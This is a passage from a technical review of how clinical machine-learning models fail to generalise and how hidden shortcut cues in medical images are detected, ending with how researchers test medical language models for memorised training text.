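Saidi and colleagues fitted the equation to published brain-imaging studies to estimate A for three conditions, and compared it with later large studies:

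| Condition | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Later large study |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91%, sample of 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80%, sample of 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75%, sample of 1,026 |

The first two large studies fall within the estimated intervals. For autism, Saidi and colleagues suggest that the large study's model could be improved, but their correction may also have left some inflation in place. They assume that every study of a condition follows the same learning curve, but large studies may recruit more varied patients, who are harder to classify, and this could lower accuracy without any error by the researchers. A decline in accuracy across a field is therefore a reason to distrust its small studies, but it can't show which of them are wrong.

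### Predicting remission in schizophrenia

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, measured how much accuracy a model loses at each step from its training data to a new trial. They used four-week results for 1,513 patients with schizophrenia from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs. Two trials enrolled adults with chronic illness, and the other three enrolled adults in a first episode, older adults and teenagers.

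The model predicted whether a patient would reach remission, meaning that their core symptoms were mild at most after four weeks. It could use 217 predictors, including symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and the assigned treatment. The model was an elastic net, a type of regression that limits the size of its weights and can set many of them to zero. The researchers scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on patients who reached remission and its accuracy on those who did not, so guessing gives 0.50.

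| Test | Average | Range | Better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the training patients themselves | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| By cross-validation within one trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| On a different trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| On the fifth trial after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The pattern was the same with three other definitions of improvement. A random forest, which can model more complex relationships, also did badly on new trials and overfitted its training patients even more.

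Memorisation produced the fall from 0.72 to 0.60, since the patients in both tests came from the same trial. The further fall to 0.54 is harder to explain. Part of it may come from selection, because the researchers chose the best of 400 settings by cross-validation and then reported the score from that same cross-validation. This kind of tuning added little bias in simulations by Vabalas and colleagues, so it probably accounts for only a small part of the further fall.

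Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. The patients may have differed too much between trials, as 47% of the first-episode patients reached remission, compared with 24% of the older adults. Yet models also transferred poorly between the most similar trials. The trials may not have recorded the information that matters, such as patients' social circumstances. Or outcomes may depend on details of recruitment and treatment that are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model trained on one trial can't learn their effect.

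In other studies, a change in how doctors measure the outcome could cause a similar fall in accuracy. That is less likely here because all five trials used the same symptom scale at four weeks, although raters can apply one scale differently.

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, replied that the model may have had too many useless predictors. They mixed patients from 18 trials at random before splitting them, which removed any systematic difference between training and test trials. An elastic net with 33 predictors (30 symptom ratings, age, sex and assignment to drug or placebo) had a balanced accuracy of 0.58. Adding 184 columns of random numbers, for a total of 217 predictors, lowered its accuracy to 0.54, the same as in the original study. Adding 104 random columns to a random forest lowered its accuracy from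 0.61 to 0.53.

The experiment shows that useless predictors alone could have caused the failure, but not that they did. Most of the 184 predictors were real measurements, and some may have been informative. The experiment also suggests a link with memorisation, because each useless predictor gives the model another way to fit individual patients.

Hieronymus and colleagues then combined five types of model, using only the 33 predictors. Balanced accuracy was 0.60 with 384 training patients and 0.63 with 4,384. On three trials kept out of training and tuning, the model trained on 4,384 patients scored 0.68. They also left out each of the 18 trials in turn. The scores for 16 were within the range expected if trials did not differ, so differences between trials do not always prevent prediction.

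Their model may still rely on the trivial fact that patients whose symptoms are already close to the cut-off for remission have less far to improve. A model can make better-than-chance predictions from that alone. The three unseen trials also had no placebo group and fewer dropouts, so they weren't an ideal test. The researchers describe scores of 0.63 to 0.68 as far from clinically useful.

In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), two of whom had also worked on the study by Chekroud and colleagues, had more success transferring models between two very different trials. After three months, 30.5% of patients were in remission in the trial of established schizophrenia, compared with 67.8% in the trial of first-episode patients. A model trained on 594 patients from the established group had a balanced accuracy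 of 69.0% in nested cross-validation, 72.6% at seven held-out sites and 63.5% in the first-episode trial. A model trained on the first-episode patients scored 62.4% internally and 65.7% in the established group.

The held-out sites had only 83 patients, about 25 of whom reached remission. Accuracy measured on so few patients is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way, so the rise from 69.0% to 72.6% is not evidence that the model worked better at those sites.

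The choice of outcome made a large difference. Models that predicted whether symptoms would fall by at least 25% did not work in the other trial. Remission depends partly on how ill a patient is at the start, whereas a percentage reduction adjusts for this. Coutts and colleagues argue that their remission model used more than initial severity, because it did better among moderately ill patients than among the mildest and most severe cases. But within four groups of patients divided by initial severity, it scored only 50% to 62%, so these differences probably contributed much of the overall 69%.

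Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, obtained more consistent results with a model of depression severity. The model was trained on 366 inpatients using only five predictors, and its predictions correlated with actual severity in all nine external samples (r = 0.48 to 0.73). However, it predicted how depressed patients were at the time, from measures such as neuroticism and general functioning, which is easier than predicting who will respond to a drug.

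### Leaving out one hospital at a time

Leave-one-hospital-out testing works like training on four trials and testing on the fifth. With data from five hospitals, developers train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each hospital has been the test set. Each time, they need to choose all inputs and settings again without using data from the test hospital, as in nested cross-validation.

Separate scores for each hospital are more informative than their average. If a model has an AUC of 0.90 at four hospitals and 0.50 at the fifth, its average is 0.82, even though it does no better than chance at the fifth. Five hospitals are also a small sample, however many patients each has, so their scores give only a rough idea of how the model will do at a sixth.

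In an external test, developers stop changing the model before they apply it to data from another hospital. If they adjust it after seeing the result, that hospital's data becomes part of the development data, and they need another hospital for testing. Such tests are still uncommon in some fields. According to a review cited in *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry*, 13.7% of 153 machine-learning studies in mental health attempted external validation, and 37.3% trained on 150 people or fewer.

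Testing on later patients from the same hospital is an alternative that takes fewer resources. Chekroud and colleagues consider it a practical option for large health systems that will use a model where they developed it. It can detect changes over time, but a model that passes may still fail at another hospital.

### Planning the number of patients

A test set should be large enough for its result to be useful. To estimate an accuracy p to within a margin d with 95% confidence, the approximate number of patients needed is

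n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

If the expected accuracy is 80%, a test set needs 246 patients to estimate it with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. The same calculation applies to sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the model detects, except that all 246 patients must have the disease. If one patient in ten has it, the test set needs about 2,460 people. Several images from one patient count as one case.

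Training requires a different calculation. Richard Riley and colleagues developed a widely used formula for ordinary regression models:

n = k / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)].

Here k is the number of predictors and R² is the Cox–Snell R², which measures the share of variation the model is expected to explain. S is the number the model's weights would need to be multiplied by to shrink them enough to correct for overfitting. Developers usually aim for an S of 0.9, meaning that about 10% of the apparent effect is overfitting.

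With an R² of 0.1, 33 predictors would require about 2,800 patients and 217 predictors about 18,400. Chekroud and colleagues had at most 1,414 training patients. An elastic net already shrinks its weights, so the sample-size formula doesn't apply to it exactly, but the comparison supports the objection that the model had too many predictors.

The formula doesn't help with a network that has millions of parameters, but developers can train the network on increasing portions of the data and plot its accuracy on new patients. If accuracy is still rising with all the data in use, more patients would probably help. A flat curve is less informative, since accuracy can also stop improving when the network relies on a shortcut.

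Reporting standards make such problems easier to spot. Coutts and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of what a study of a prediction model should report, and registered their plan in advance. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning*, which covers the diagnosis of appendicitis in children, recommends registering studies in advance, reporting them fully whatever the result, and sharing data and code. It found that studies in its field almost never did these things. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* recommends a recent checklist from the European federation for laboratory medicine.

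Registration makes it harder to hide the 19 models that did worse than the one reported. Checklists can still miss problems. Hieronymus and colleagues point out that PROBAST, a common tool for judging risk of bias in prediction studies, does not address using internal scores to evaluate models with many predictors and few patients.

### What a fall or a pass can mean

If the test is large enough, a drop in accuracy on an external test shows that the model works less well at the new hospital. Memorisation, a shortcut or a real change in the patients can each cause such a drop, so the drop alone doesn't show which is responsible.

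Some performance measures change when the mix of patients changes, even if the model treats each type of patient as before. Suppose a model detects 90% of people with a disease and correctly clears 70% of those without it. In a study where half the people have the disease, its accuracy is 80%, and 75% of its positive diagnoses are correct. In a clinic where one person in ten has it, its accuracy is 72%, and only 25% of its positive diagnoses are correct. The AUC does not depend on how common the disease is, but it can still fall if patients at the new hospital have milder disease, which is harder to detect.

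Further comparisons can narrow down the cause:

| Cause of the fall | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Chance | The interval around the external score includes the internal score |
| Memorisation or leakage | Accuracy also falls for new patients at the original hospital, under a clean split |
| Shortcut | Accuracy holds for new patients at the original hospital, but falls there too when researchers balance the suspected cue |
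| Different patients | Accuracy recovers when researchers compare patients of similar age and severity |
| Different outcome measurement | Accuracy recovers when the same experts relabel cases from both hospitals |

It also helps to train a separate model on the new hospital's patients and test it there by nested cross-validation. If this local model does well, the new hospital's data contain a usable signal that the original model missed, though that signal could be a local shortcut. If the local model does badly too, the new patients may be harder to diagnose or too few to learn from. These causes can occur together, as in the schizophrenia trials.

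A large enough fall in accuracy can point more clearly to a shortcut. Some networks in the COVID-19 experiments by Dhont and colleagues did worse than guessing, which memorisation or harder cases would not normally cause.

Good accuracy at a new hospital shows that the model's predictions work there, which is useful whatever the explanation. If none of the training patients appear in the new data, the model probably does not depend mainly on recalling them. But it may still rely on a shortcut that also works at the new hospital.

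A pneumonia model that detects only whether staff took a radiograph at the bedside with a portable machine can be as accurate at a new hospital as at the original one. If staff at the original hospital did this for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it, the model has an AUC of 0.80. Its AUC will be the same at a new hospital with the same percentages. Testing the model at more hospitals would not expose the problem if they all take the sickest patients' radiographs at the bedside. The model would still miss every patient with early pneumonia who was well enough to walk to the radiology department.

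An external test is therefore most informative when the suspected cue differs between the hospitals. Testing at a hospital that uses portable machines for nearly everyone, or for nobody, would show whether the model depends on the type of machine, even if that hospital had fewer patients than one with the same routine as the training hospital.

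## How hidden cues are detected

An external test exposes a shortcut only if the cue works differently at the new hospital, and many developers have data from only one hospital. They can still test for the cue directly by changing the model's input and recording its output. They can also examine the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an image before it gives an answer. An auditor would normally start by changing the input, because a representation can contain information that doesn't affect the answers.

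### Predicting the diagnosis from the cue alone

The simplest test is to train a small model to predict the diagnosis from the suspected cue alone, without the image. This requires a record of the cue, such as the scanner or the ward, for each patient. If the small model's AUC is close to the image model's, the dataset contains a shortcut. In the hip fracture study by Badgeley and colleagues, hospital-process variables predicted fractures better than the image did.

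In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) set a baseline for chest radiographs by predicting diagnoses from only the patient's birth year, the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, which can indicate a bedside image. The AUC ranged from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). An image model with an AUC of 0.77 for cardiomegaly would therefore perform no better than predictions from these three facts, which staff already had.

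A high baseline shows that a model could use the cue, but not that it does. The baseline covers only recorded cues, so a low one is reassuring only about those. To check for unrecorded cues, the auditor can train a model on only the background of each image, which is a form of masking. If the suspected cue is the patient's identity, the block permutation test described earlier is more suitable.

### Comparing patients with and without a chest drain

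A model that seems to recognise a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) may only be detecting the drain that doctors inserted to treat it. To test for this, an auditor labels which test images show a drain and calculates the AUC separately for patients with and without one.

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks on up to 24,000 radiographs from CheXpert, a public dataset from Stanford. Two data science students labelled drains by hand until they had found 300 images with both a pneumothorax and a drain. The researchers also tested the networks on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in which a radiologist had labelled the drains. Each test set had 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 without, and only the share with drains varied.

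| Pneumothorax images in the test set | AUC, CheXpert | AUC, NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with a drain | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with a drain | 0.767 | 0.655 |

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had earlier found a larger difference on NIH images, where the AUC was 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. On CheXpert, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images only reduced the gap from 0.104 to 0.080.

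Patients with drains may have had larger collapses, which are easier to see, so severity could explain part of the gap in AUC. The test sets had no images showing a drain without a pneumothorax. False alarms on such images would be stronger evidence that a model detects drains than a difference in AUC. The method also requires the auditor to know what to label.

### Hiding part of the image

Auditors can use masking without suspecting a specific cue, because it requires only an outline of the region where the disease should appear. They hide either that region or everything else. A model that relies on signs of disease inside the region should fail when given only the background.

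Sourget and colleagues applied this to 93,203 radiographs from the PadChest dataset. They used one network to outline the lungs, then trained separate networks on full images, images without the lungs, and the lungs alone. They cut along either the exact outline or a rectangle around it, because an exact outline still shows the shape of the lungs.

All the networks did well when the test images were masked in the same way as their training images. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93. Pneumonia is inside the lungs, but networks trained only on images with the whole lung rectangle removed still detected it with an AUC of 0.74.

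The networks trained on full images gave clearer evidence of a shortcut. For all five conditions in the study, they did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. When everything outside the exact lung outline was hidden, they were near or below chance for pneumonia, effusion and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung).

Some conditions are partly visible outside the lungs, so Sourget and colleagues checked what a doctor could see there. A radiology resident with five years of experience examined images with the lungs hidden and found two of the 35 cases of the five conditions. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when only the lungs are hidden. The networks must therefore have used information that a trained reader could not, or would not, use for diagnosis. This information was mostly specific to PadChest, since networks trained on images without the lungs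 had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.63 on full images from another dataset.

The same test gave a different result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers used 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, from three types of camera:

| Visible part of the image, in training and testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.68 |
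| Disc only, exact outline | 0.78 |
| Disc only, rectangle | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc, exact outline | 0.58 |
| Everything except the disc, rectangle | 0.44 |

This is roughly what one would expect from a model that relies on the disc. But doctors look at the proportions of structures within the disc, and its overall size is not a sign of glaucoma. When the researchers enlarged the mask around the disc in only one of the two diagnostic groups, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. The networks were evidently sensitive to the size of the visible area, so they may have used disc size as a shortcut. The enlarged masks also revealed a ring of surrounding tissue, so size may not fully explain the rise in AUC. Either way, masking cannot distinguish a core from a shortcut feature when both are in the same region.

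A model trained on full images may fail on a masked image simply because it looks unlike anything in the training data. In *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery*, Haynes, Johnston and Elyan (2024) controlled for this by placing a black box over the lungs in one copy of each test image and over a random area in another. They trained or fine-tuned the networks, which came from well-known COVID-19 studies or used common designs, on a dataset with only 184 COVID-19 radiographs and 5,000 others.

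| Network | AUC, random area hidden | AUC, lungs hidden | AUC on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 0.999 | 0.842 | 0.510–0.553 |
| Deep-COVID | 0.982 | 0.910 | 0.609–0.677 |
| DenseNet, pretrained on everyday photographs | 0.917 | 0.877 | 0.569–0.718 |
| DenseNet, pretrained on chest radiographs | 0.864 | 0.614 | 0.772–0.825 |

The first three networks could still identify most COVID-19 images without seeing the lungs, and they did badly on other datasets. The fourth did best on other datasets and lost much more accuracy when the lungs were hidden. Its earlier training had included more than 3,000 COVID-19 images from another source, so greater reliance on the lungs may not explain its better results on other datasets.

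A box fitted to the lungs can also reveal the size of the chest. Masking does not remove a cue that covers the whole image, such as the contrast or noise that probably revealed the source of the images in the COVID-19 experiments by Dhont and colleagues. Researchers use the most extreme form of masking, removing the image altogether, on language models that answer questions about scans.

### Editing one feature

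Editing is more precise than masking because it changes one feature and leaves the rest of the image alone. The auditor runs the model on both versions and subtracts:

effect of the edit = score after the edit − score before it.

Suppose an auditor edits 20 radiographs of healthy lungs to add a chest drain, and the model's average pneumothorax score rises from 0.15 to 0.45. The patients and scanners have not changed, so the edit must have caused the increase. To check whether the model is responding to the drain rather than to any added object, the auditor could add a wire unrelated to pneumothorax, of similar length and brightness, to the same original images.

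Real models can fail tests for hidden cues. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite an experiment by Winkler and colleagues, who added surgical skin markings to close-up photographs of skin. The markings could change a network's answer even though the lesion was the same.

Removing a pacemaker from an image is harder than adding a pen mark, because the tissue behind the pacemaker has to be filled in. Researchers now do this with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Sourget and colleagues describe two examples. Weng and colleagues marked the area to change with an automatically drawn mask. Pérez-García and colleagues marked both an area to change and an area to leave unchanged, and described the edit in text.

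Protecting part of the image matters because an image generator can learn the same shortcut as the classifier. If nearly all the drains in the generator's training data were in patients with collapsed lungs, it might alter the lung when asked to remove a drain. The classifier's score would then change for a legitimate medical reason, and the auditor would wrongly blame the drain. A radiologist should therefore check a sample of the edited images. Editing can test only the cues that the auditor has thought of, and a negative result applies only to that particular edit.

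### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours an image according to how much each area contributed to the model's answer. It needs only the model and an image, so in principle it could reveal a cue that nobody suspected.

SHAP, the method Sourget and colleagues used, divides the image into patches and hides different combinations of them. A patch's contribution is the average change in the model's output when that patch is revealed, over all the orders in which the patches could be revealed. In an invented example, a model for cardiomegaly sees two patches, one with the heart and one with a pacemaker:

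| Visible patches | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Heart | 0.4 |
| Pacemaker | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.8 |

Revealing the heart adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0.4. The pacemaker adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0.3. Together they account for the full rise from 0.1 to 0.8. A real image has too many patches to test every combination, so the researchers limited the method to 1,000 evaluations per image.

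When the networks predicted cardiomegaly on real radiographs, SHAP highlighted both the heart and the pacemaker. Saliency maps can therefore reveal a cue that is visible and confined to one place. Haynes and colleagues report that DeGrave and colleagues also used saliency maps to find that COVID-19 networks relied on shoulder position and on the letters that mark left and right.

Other results were harder to interpret. When the lungs were hidden, SHAP highlighted the edges of the radiograph for no apparent reason. In the eye photographs, it highlighted the optic disc, but the map could not show whether the network was using the disc's size or its internal proportions. It also highlighted the border of the photograph, which looks different for each camera.

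In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well explanations of a model's behaviour would reveal a hidden cue to someone who did not already know about it. They added artificial cues to the training images, confirmed that the models relied on them, and then tried methods including saliency maps, measures of a model's sensitivity to chosen concepts, and rankings of the most influential training examples. None was effective when the cue was unknown, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps also gave false alarms, suggesting that models relied on a cue when they did not.

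*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general this result is and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from models that learned a shortcut with explanations from models that did not. This comparison is a reasonable way to rank explanation methods, but a hospital auditing a single model usually has no shortcut-free version to compare it with. In practice, a saliency map is useful for suggesting possible shortcuts, which the auditor can then test by editing or masking the image.

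### Probes and the patient's race

A probe is a small classifier that tests what information a model's representation contains. The auditor freezes the trained model, removes its final layer and trains a new one, the probe, to predict a different attribute, such as the scanner or the patient's sex. The auditor needs labels for that attribute, and scores the probe on how well it predicts the attribute in new patients.

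Probes attracted attention after *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed how much personal information a radiograph contains. The researchers first trained whole networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, including on data from other hospitals. Radiologists had generally believed that race could not be identified from such images.

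None of the explanations tested accounted for how well the models predicted race from medical images. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a model given age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Models given one-ninth of an image usually predicted race almost as well as those given the whole image. Blacking out the areas that saliency maps highlighted lowered the AUC, but it was still at least 0.67.

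The finding may not hold for every type of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less well, especially at other institutions. The researchers concluded that the networks inferred race from known confounders.

Gichoya and colleagues found that probes could predict race from the representations of networks trained only to detect disease in radiographs. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reported similar results for age, sex and race in models for radiology, eye disease and skin disease.

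Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, objected that this does not show that the models use race. They ran the same probe on three networks and measured how well it distinguished each racial group from the others:

| Network under the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in radiographs | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
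| Trained only on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The second network had not been trained on radiographs, so it could not have learned to extract race from them, yet the probe did as well on it as on the disease network. The probe also did better than chance on an untrained network. A probe learns its own weights, so it can use information that the model's original final layer does not.

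Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with "100% sensitivity but unknown specificity". This overstates the sensitivity, because a simple probe can miss information that the model stores in a complicated form. A good score shows only that the information is available to the model. An auditor should at least run the same probe on an untrained network and on one trained on unrelated images.

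One way to test whether a model uses the information is to remove it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this with images from 60,518 patients at a Boston hospital. For each of 24 patient attributes, they followed these steps:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts the numbers in a network's representation from the attribute.
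2. Subtract the predicted part.
3. Train a new classifier for each radiographic finding on what remains.
4. Record how far the AUC falls.

Probes could predict sex with an AUC of 0.942, but removing information about sex lowered the AUC for radiographic findings by less than 0.001 on average. Probes could predict race with an AUC of 0.83, and removing that information lowered the AUC for findings by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict (AUC 0.774), but removing information about it lowered the AUC for findings the most, by 0.018. This drop is not evidence of a shortcut, because heart failure causes changes that are visible on a radiograph.

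The subtraction removes only linear information. A more flexible probe could still predict sex and race afterwards, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91. The study therefore shows that simple classifiers built on these networks make little direct use of sex and race, but a fully trained network might still use them.

### Changing how strongly a model encodes an attribute

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained many versions of a model to encode an attribute to different degrees, and checked whether the pattern of errors changed with the strength of the encoding. If a model uses age as a shortcut, its errors should depend less on age when it encodes age more weakly.

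The main example was a network that detects pleural effusion. A second output predicted the patient's age from the same representation. A setting controlled how age prediction affected training. Positive values pushed the network to encode age more strongly, and negative values pushed it to discard age. Five training runs at each of 25 values produced 125 models.

They measured two things for each model. The first was how accurately a probe could predict age from the representation. The second was how much the model's errors depended on age, which they called separation. To calculate it, they fitted

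log-odds of a positive answer = a + b × age

once for patients with an effusion and once for those without. Separation is the average size of the two slopes b. A value of 0 means that neither sensitivity nor the false-alarm rate changes steadily with age. At 0.02, the odds of a positive answer change by about 22% per decade of age, because e^(0.02 × 10) is 1.22.

Finally, they calculated the correlation between separation and the probe's error in predicting age. A negative correlation indicates a shortcut, because models with less information about age also had errors that depended less on age. To check the method, they removed training examples to strengthen or weaken the link between age and effusion. They also applied the method to a skin model that identifies acne.

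| Training data | Difference in average age, with and without the condition | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, link weakened | Close to 0 | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The effusion results changed as one would expect if the method works, and they also support Glocker and colleagues' objection. Among models that encoded age about equally strongly, the average separation was 0.0016 with the balanced data and 0.0384 with the biased data. These correspond to changes in the odds of about 2% and 47% per decade. How strongly a model encodes age is therefore a poor guide to how much its errors depend on age. The biased data also gave a slightly higher AUC than the original result (0.901 compared with 0.882), so a developer looking only at the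 AUC would have preferred the worse models.

Brown and colleagues present acne as a case where errors differ by age for a reason other than a shortcut. The model was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, but this difference did not depend significantly on how strongly the model encoded age. That conclusion is less secure than the effusion results, because the correlation for acne is not much weaker than the one in the original effusion data, which they treat as evidence of a shortcut. The two correlations fall on opposite sides of the usual p = 0.05 threshold.

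Brown and colleagues also found that errors in detecting cardiomegaly correlated with how strongly the models encoded race (correlation 0.469, p < 0.001). The correlation is positive because they measured encoding here by the probe's AUC rather than its error. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues, who found that removing race barely changed the difference in AUC between racial groups. But Brown and colleagues retrained whole networks and compared error rates, while Kim and colleagues removed linear information from frozen networks and compared AUCs. A network can have different error rates for two groups at a given decision threshold even if it ranks patients equally well in both.

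### Combining detectors

Each method can miss cues that others detect, so an auditor might run several and see whether they agree. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, April 2026) presents free software for this, with over 20 detection methods. The paper benchmarks the 13 that need only a model's representations, the diagnoses and a label for the suspected attribute.

The software looks for cases where

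I(E; A | Y) > 0.

E is the representation, A is the attribute, such as the scanner, and Y is the diagnosis. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information E contains about A among patients with the same diagnosis. The diagnosis must be held fixed because, when the disease is more common among patients imaged on one scanner, even a representation that contains only signs of disease contains some information about the scanner.

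For example, suppose that half the patients with each diagnosis were scanned on scanner X, and that E is a single yes-or-no value. I is 1 bit if E always matches the scanner, 0.53 bits if it matches 90% of the time, and 0 if it is unrelated to the scanner. Real representations contain hundreds of numbers, so I is very hard to calculate directly. Detectors such as probes, clustering, statistical tests and comparisons of predictions between groups are practical substitutes.

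Cajas and colleagues first tested 12 of the 13 detectors on artificial data, where they knew whether a cue was present. Three raised an alarm on every dataset without a cue:

- bias direction, which looks for a single direction in the representation that separates the groups;
- sufficient input subsets, which looks for small parts of the input that are enough for a prediction;
- demographic parity, which checks whether positive predictions are equally common in each group.

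An alarm from any of these three detectors is uninformative by itself. Some other detectors became unreliable with longer representations. For example, one that tests for frequency patterns raised an alarm on every cue-free dataset when the representation had 512 numbers.

Requiring at least seven of the 12 detectors to agree removed all the false alarms. Three of the detectors always raise an alarm, so in practice the rule requires at least four of the other nine to agree. It detected cues that shifted the affected numbers by at least half a standard deviation, but missed a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, which only two of those nine detected.

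The researchers then looked for patients' sex, age and race in the representations of networks applied to real radiographs. On 2,000 CheXpert images, 6 to 8 of the 13 detectors detected sex, depending on the network. Without the three unreliable detectors, this fell to 3 to 5 out of 10. For race in the Boston images, usually only two of those ten gave a positive result. With RAD-DINO, a network trained on radiographs, one of the two was the frequency detector. RAD-DINO's representation has 768 numbers, more than the length at which that detector always gave false alarms, so the only remaining evidence came from a single clustering method.

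Cajas and colleagues suggest that disagreement between detectors is informative too. Their probes found sex in most networks but never race, which they take to mean that race is encoded in a more complicated way. Yet simple probes that Glocker and colleagues trained on more than 76,000 images predicted race from CheXpert images with AUCs of about 0.78. The probes in ShortKit-ML may therefore have missed race because they had fewer images or a stricter threshold.

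Even unanimous agreement would show only that a representation contains an attribute. Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not rely on an attribute its representation contains. Patients with the same diagnosis can also differ in severity. If the sickest pneumonia patients are X-rayed at the bedside with a portable machine, a representation that correctly captures severity will also reveal the type of machine.

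### What a small study can test

Several of these studies used tens of thousands of images. A hospital with 200 patients can run some of the tests but not others:

| Test | With about 200 patients |
|---|---|
| Cue-only baseline | Possible with a few cues |
| Groups with and without the cue | Detects only large differences |
| Masking | Detects only large effects |
| Editing | Possible with a few dozen images |
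| Saliency maps | Possible, but only to suggest cues |
| Probes | Detect only strongly encoded attributes |
| Varying the encoding | Not reliable |
| Combined detectors | Not reliable if either group is very small |

Comparing groups is difficult because one may be tiny. With 20 patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain and 100 people who have no pneumothorax, the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.77 extends about 13 points either way. The 8-point difference that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found on CheXpert would be undetectable in groups this small.

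Editing needs far fewer images because it compares each image with its own edited version. If adding a drain had no consistent effect, the model's score would rise in at least 15 of 20 images only about 2% of the time.

Probes can memorise their training data. DenseNet-121, a common network, represents each image with 1,024 numbers, enough for even a linear probe to memorise the labels of 200 patients. Only a probe's score on held-out patients is evidence that the network encodes an attribute, and a small study has too few of these patients to detect a weakly encoded one. Cajas and colleagues consider probe and clustering results unreliable when the smaller group has fewer than 20 members.

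The method used by Brown and colleagues is the most demanding because it requires training many models and estimating how error rates change with age. Their main experiment used a test set of 17,723 images. They warn that small subgroups can make the method's results misleading.

A team with a small dataset can audit its finished model on public radiographs with labelled drains, including those that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues released. This works for cues that appear in many hospitals, such as drains and pacemakers. A cue specific to the team's hospital, such as one scanner's noise pattern, will not be in the public images, so the team has to look for it in its own data.

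## What language models retain from medical fine-tuning

A language model writes text, so researchers can look for memorisation by checking whether it reproduces its training records. The usual test has four steps:

1. Take a record from the training data and keep only its first 50 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word.
2. Give the model this opening and let it write the next 500 tokens.
3. Compare the output with the rest of the record, and count a match if at least 30 tokens in a row are identical.
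4. Repeat this for many records and report the percentage that match.

A stricter version requires 50 identical tokens in a row. Longer openings, of up to 500 tokens, usually produce more matches because they give the model more context.

The test works poorly for exam questions, whose answer options are often only a few words long. For these, researchers remove one option from a multiple-choice question in the training set, ask the model to supply another, and count how often it writes the missing one.

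Both tests need a baseline because a model with some medical knowledge could supply a missing option without ever having seen the question. For example, it could suggest pericarditis (inflammation around the heart) if a question about a man with sudden chest pain listed only a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung and a tear in the main artery. If a fine-tuned model regenerates 20% of missing options and the untuned model regenerates 14%, only the difference of 6 percentage points suggests recall. Feldman's memorisation score uses the same logic, but compares models whose training data differ by one example instead of a whole dataset.

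### Guidelines, exam questions and patient notes

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) ran these tests after continued pretraining (training a general model further on raw medical text), fine-tuning on exam questions, and fine-tuning on hospital records. The comparison models in the table are general models from the same family, or the same model before fine-tuning.

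| Training text | Model | What had to match | Trained on the text | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | Meditron-7B | 30 tokens | 10.48% | 1.23% |
| Clinical guidelines | Med-Llama-3-8B | 30 tokens | 11.33% | 5.77% |
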